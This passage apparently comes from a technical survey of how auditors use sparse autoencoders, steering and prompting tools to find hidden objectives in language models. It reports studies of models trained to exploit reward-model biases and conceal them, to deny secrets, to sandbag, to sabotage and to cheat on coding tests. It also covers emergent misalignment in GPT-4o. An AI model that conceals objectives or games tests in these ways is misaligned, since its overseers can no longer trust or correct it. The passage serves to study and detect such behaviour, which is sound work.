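Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search everything. The agents tended to assume that the flaw came from the later stages of training, so they searched there when they could. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately.

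The NLA had some advantages that an auditor might lack. It began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper. The part that writes explanations might have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activation. Results from a later layer are some evidence that it didn't rely on that knowledge alone, because explanations from NLAs for that layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. But the team chose the successful layer, just before the middle of the model, because earlier research had found a latent for reward-model bias there. An auditor without that research might have chosen the later layer and missed the motive.

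The scoring may also have slightly favoured the NLA. The team added a rule giving credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier scoring had undervalued such evidence. Two team members checked the revised scoring against their own judgements of 22 reports before applying it to all the runs.

### A general dictionary on an open copy

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar flaw into Llama 3.3 70B. They began with the same synthetic documents. They then generated several answers to each prompt, scored them by how many of the applicable biases they exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They left five biases out of this later training, but the model learned to exploit those too, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not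 just a list of habits.

A final stage trained the model to resist questioning. Afterwards, it almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it or supplied the beginning of the model's answer. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. In Anthropic's original game, these two techniques had revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples.

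The team then applied a public SAE trained on ordinary chats, not on the synthetic documents. They summed each latent's activation on the token before the assistant's reply across many prompts and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One fired where the model exploited a bias, for example by inserting a country's population in parentheses, using unnecessary decimal places or encouraging the user to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study.

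A general dictionary can therefore contain a latent related to a planted objective, but it is less clear whether an auditor would recognise it. In the original Llama model, the latent fired mainly on chemistry, technology and other technical content, including machine learning. A label based on those texts would not suggest a hidden objective. The researchers already knew the objective, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

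### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had more success with a general dictionary when they compared a flawed model with its earlier version. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the OpenAI team produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice, for instance, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

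The team trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on middle-layer activations from the base version of GPT-4o. The activations came from 136 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, and the training needed no examples of the bad advice. The team expected that the representations responsible for the broad change in behaviour had already formed during pretraining.

To find them, the team compared the chat model before and after the harmful training:

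1. Run both versions on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, and calculate the average value of each latent $i$ in each version.
2. Rank the latents by the increase,
$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}},$$
and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model by adding each latent's direction to its activations, and select the latents that cause the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Then check whether subtracting the directions reduces misalignment in the flawed models.
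4. Interpret the selected latents by reading the texts on which they fire most strongly.

This left ten latents. The one with the strongest effect ranked tenth of 2.1 million by size of increase, so someone reading down the list would have reached it quickly. It fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, and in chats it fired on prompts that tried to bypass safety training by giving the model a persona. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Many of the other nine concerned sarcasm or fiction, including one for sarcastically bad advice.

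Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the flawed models suppressed their misalignment. The direction can therefore cause misalignment and contributes to it in the flawed models, but it does not account for everything they do. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the flawed models.

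### A warning before the behaviour appears

The toxic persona latent also revealed a problem that the behavioural test missed. Wang and colleagues mixed correct training examples with different proportions of bad ones. When 5 percent of the examples were bad, the latent's activity rose substantially, but the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the proportion reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

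The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model again scored zero on the main misalignment test, but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests. A latent chosen for one kind of misalignment can therefore help detect another.

However, an auditor who monitored only this latent would have missed some misaligned models. These models became slightly misaligned after training on text written by people, but the latent was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause, because these models also gave more incoherent answers.

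The team had chosen the latent using models they already knew to be misaligned. To see what they could have found without that knowledge, they ranked latents again using only the data from the harmful training, without the 44 test questions. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person could read the examples for 100 latents and might notice the pattern. But using steering to decide which latents mattered would require some idea of which behaviour to look for.

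### Why comparison made the flaw visible

The dictionary could readily learn these personas because novels, satire and news reports contain many characters. Wang and colleagues report that several of the latents track properties that last through long stretches of a document. The decoder bias cannot absorb these properties because they differ between documents. Fine-tuning on bad advice may then have strengthened personas that made such advice more likely.

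Comparing two models helps even when the variable never changes in the flawed one. If one latent represents a persona accurately, its average increase is $(q_1 - q_0)a$. This is the same formula as for contrasting prompts, but here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the shares of tokens on which the persona is active before and after training. The increase is largest, at $a$, when the persona is always off before training and always on afterwards. An SAE trained only on the flawed model's answers might absorb such a persona into the bias.

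The comparison misses a flaw that is equally strong in both versions, because there is no increase to detect. It can also miss a flaw that a trigger activates in one conversation in 10,000, because the average increase is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if the flaw were always active. A test with 44 questions would probably not contain the trigger. An auditor therefore needs an earlier version without the flaw and transcripts from the later version in which the flaw is active.

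Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it reliably and had questions that revealed it. The harmful training was also short and narrow, so the misaligned persona was likely to be one of the largest changes. Longer training could change a model's representations so much that an SAE trained on the earlier version no longer fits. For those cases, Wang and colleagues suggest crosscoders, which can learn one dictionary from the activations of both versions.

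### Hit rates in AuditBench

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on a wider range of flaws. Its 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents about it. Each model was then trained not to confess to the behaviour, using one of two methods.

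The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating a model, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs. The table shows overall success rates for some of the tools, which the agent had in addition to ordinary conversation.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Varied plain-text prompts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
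| Varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied beginnings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts, and none needed access to activations. The SAE gave little benefit for any type of target, although some white-box tools (those that read or change a model's activations) were useful on easier targets.

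For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the agent's average success rate was 46.9 percent with white-box tools and 40.2 percent without. With the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations.

The SAE helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. It asked about AI policy because latents about AI governance and criticism of government systems were active, and continued until the bias became clear. However, two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in ordinary language, succeeded in 14.

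### Why relevant latents did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues produced evidence for the agent by running each model on 50 general prompts. They took the 50 most active latents at each token and discarded tokens where those latents had no common theme. This filter made the output readable, but it could also discard a single important latent that was active alongside unrelated ones.

General prompts are also unlikely to activate a flaw that depends on a specific situation. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this bias. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and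 14 of 16 on another.

In another case, the agent did not use a good clue from the SAE. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions was active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor cannot tell from a latent for a subject what the model does wrong on that subject. A stronger agent might have made the connection, so these success rates partly measure Claude Haiku 4.5's ability to use the evidence.

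The amount of output makes such clues harder to notice. Anthropic reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or wording. In a separate project on explaining unexpected behaviour, Anthropic found that agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model.

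### Secrets that the model does not need for its answer

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether white-box tools can reveal a secret in a single exchange. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, some to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, and some to assume the user was male or female while denying that they knew the user's gender. They told a smaller model, acting as auditor, what kind of secret to look for, which made the task easier than an open-ended audit.

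SAE latents generally improved the auditor's guesses when the model was using its secret to answer an ordinary question. Latents from an untrained version of the model helped little or not at all, so the useful signal came from the secret rather than the question. Lists of related words worked better than written descriptions of the latents, which were often too broad for secrets like these.

The latents were less useful when someone asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without activating its knowledge of the secret, especially if the secret is a single word, and then the activations contain nothing for an SAE to find. Supplying the beginning of the model's answer worked much better, with success rates above 90 percent for the encoded instructions and the user's gender.

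The team's method for choosing latents also disadvantages variables that are nearly always active. They scored each latent by

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average value on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in a larger body of text on which it fires. With natural logarithms, the second factor is about 11.5 for a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 and about 0.9 for one that fires on 40 percent of tokens. It is zero for a latent that always fires, however strong that latent is. This filters out latents for grammar and punctuation, but it would also filter out one for a secret that influenced every answer.

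Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to detect. In an early version of the experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model only on examples related to the secret. The models' activations became biased towards it, which made white-box tools look far too effective on the secret word. The team corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly warn that the narrow training in *AuditBench* may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually would.

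### What a find and an empty search can support

A suspicious latent gives an auditor a hypothesis to test. The auditor can check whether the latent is equally active in a version of the model without the suspected flaw, whether steering with it changes the behaviour, and whether new prompts or the training data confirm the suspicion. In the GPT-4o study, the comparison and steering together were much stronger evidence than the label "toxic persona" would have been alone.

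Without such checks, a finding can easily be a false alarm. In the first phase of Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looking for models that deliberately underperformed classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that did not underperform deliberately. In *AuditBench*, an agent had ten guesses per run and succeeded in about 36 percent of runs using conversation alone. If each successful run contained one correct guess, fewer than 4 percent of guesses described the planted behaviour.

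Auditors who confirm one flaw also learn little about whether others remain. An auditor of Anthropic's model could correctly conclude that it was biased towards chocolate and still miss the objective behind that bias.

An empty search is harder to interpret, because there is no result to check. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that the model has a certain kind of flaw, and the search would find it with probability $s$ if it were there. If false alarms never happen, the probability that the flaw is present after an empty search is

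$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}$$

If the probability $\pi$ that a model has a flaw is 10 percent before a search, and an agent with a success rate $s$ of 13 percent finds nothing, the probability falls only to 8.8 percent. It falls to 6.1 percent with the pooled agents' success rate of 42 percent, and to 2.7 percent with the human teams' rate of 75 percent (three of four). These success rates come from one model with a planted flaw, and $s$ could be much lower for a flaw that was not planted.

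Repeating the search helps only if the failures are independent. If each run has a 13 percent chance of finding the flaw, at least one of ten independent runs would find it about three quarters of the time. But if the dictionary has no latent for the flaw, or the prompts never activate it, every run can fail for the same reason.

An audit that finds nothing is more informative if the auditor has shown that the same method finds comparable flaws. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without concealing it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two normal models. The team concluded that Anthropic's audits would detect overt sabotage by its current models, a much narrower claim than that the models have no hidden objectives. Three models is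 also a small sample. A method that catches only 37 percent of such models would still catch all three about 5 percent of the time.

### The case for keeping SAEs in an audit

Prompting tools did better than SAEs in *AuditBench* and in the tests with secrets, and linear probes usually detect a known concept better than SAEs do. The argument for also using SAEs is that auditors don't have to name the flaw or find a prompt that makes the model reveal it. However, the relevant variable must be active and have a recognisable latent. Peng and colleagues point out that the concept such a search finds can be familiar, as sarcasm was to the OpenAI researchers, as long as nobody knew in advance that it was relevant.

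The GPT-4o study is the best support for this argument. Wang and colleagues found that the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test and let them make progress faster than simpler methods for analysing activations did. They also used it to find a latent that reacted to bad training data before the behavioural test did. They could then use that latent much like a probe to check new models for the same problem.

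SAEs may also fail in different cases from behavioural tests. The Llama model that resisted nearly all questioning still activated a latent when it exploited reward-model biases. But the *AuditBench* models trained more strongly against confessing were also harder to audit with white-box tools, so training a model to conceal a flaw can hinder both approaches. Even in the benchmark's clearest success for SAEs, the bias against AI regulation, prompting found the flaw more often. To justify the extra work, an SAE would have to find flaws that prompting tools miss, or find flaws sooner, as it did with GPT-4o.
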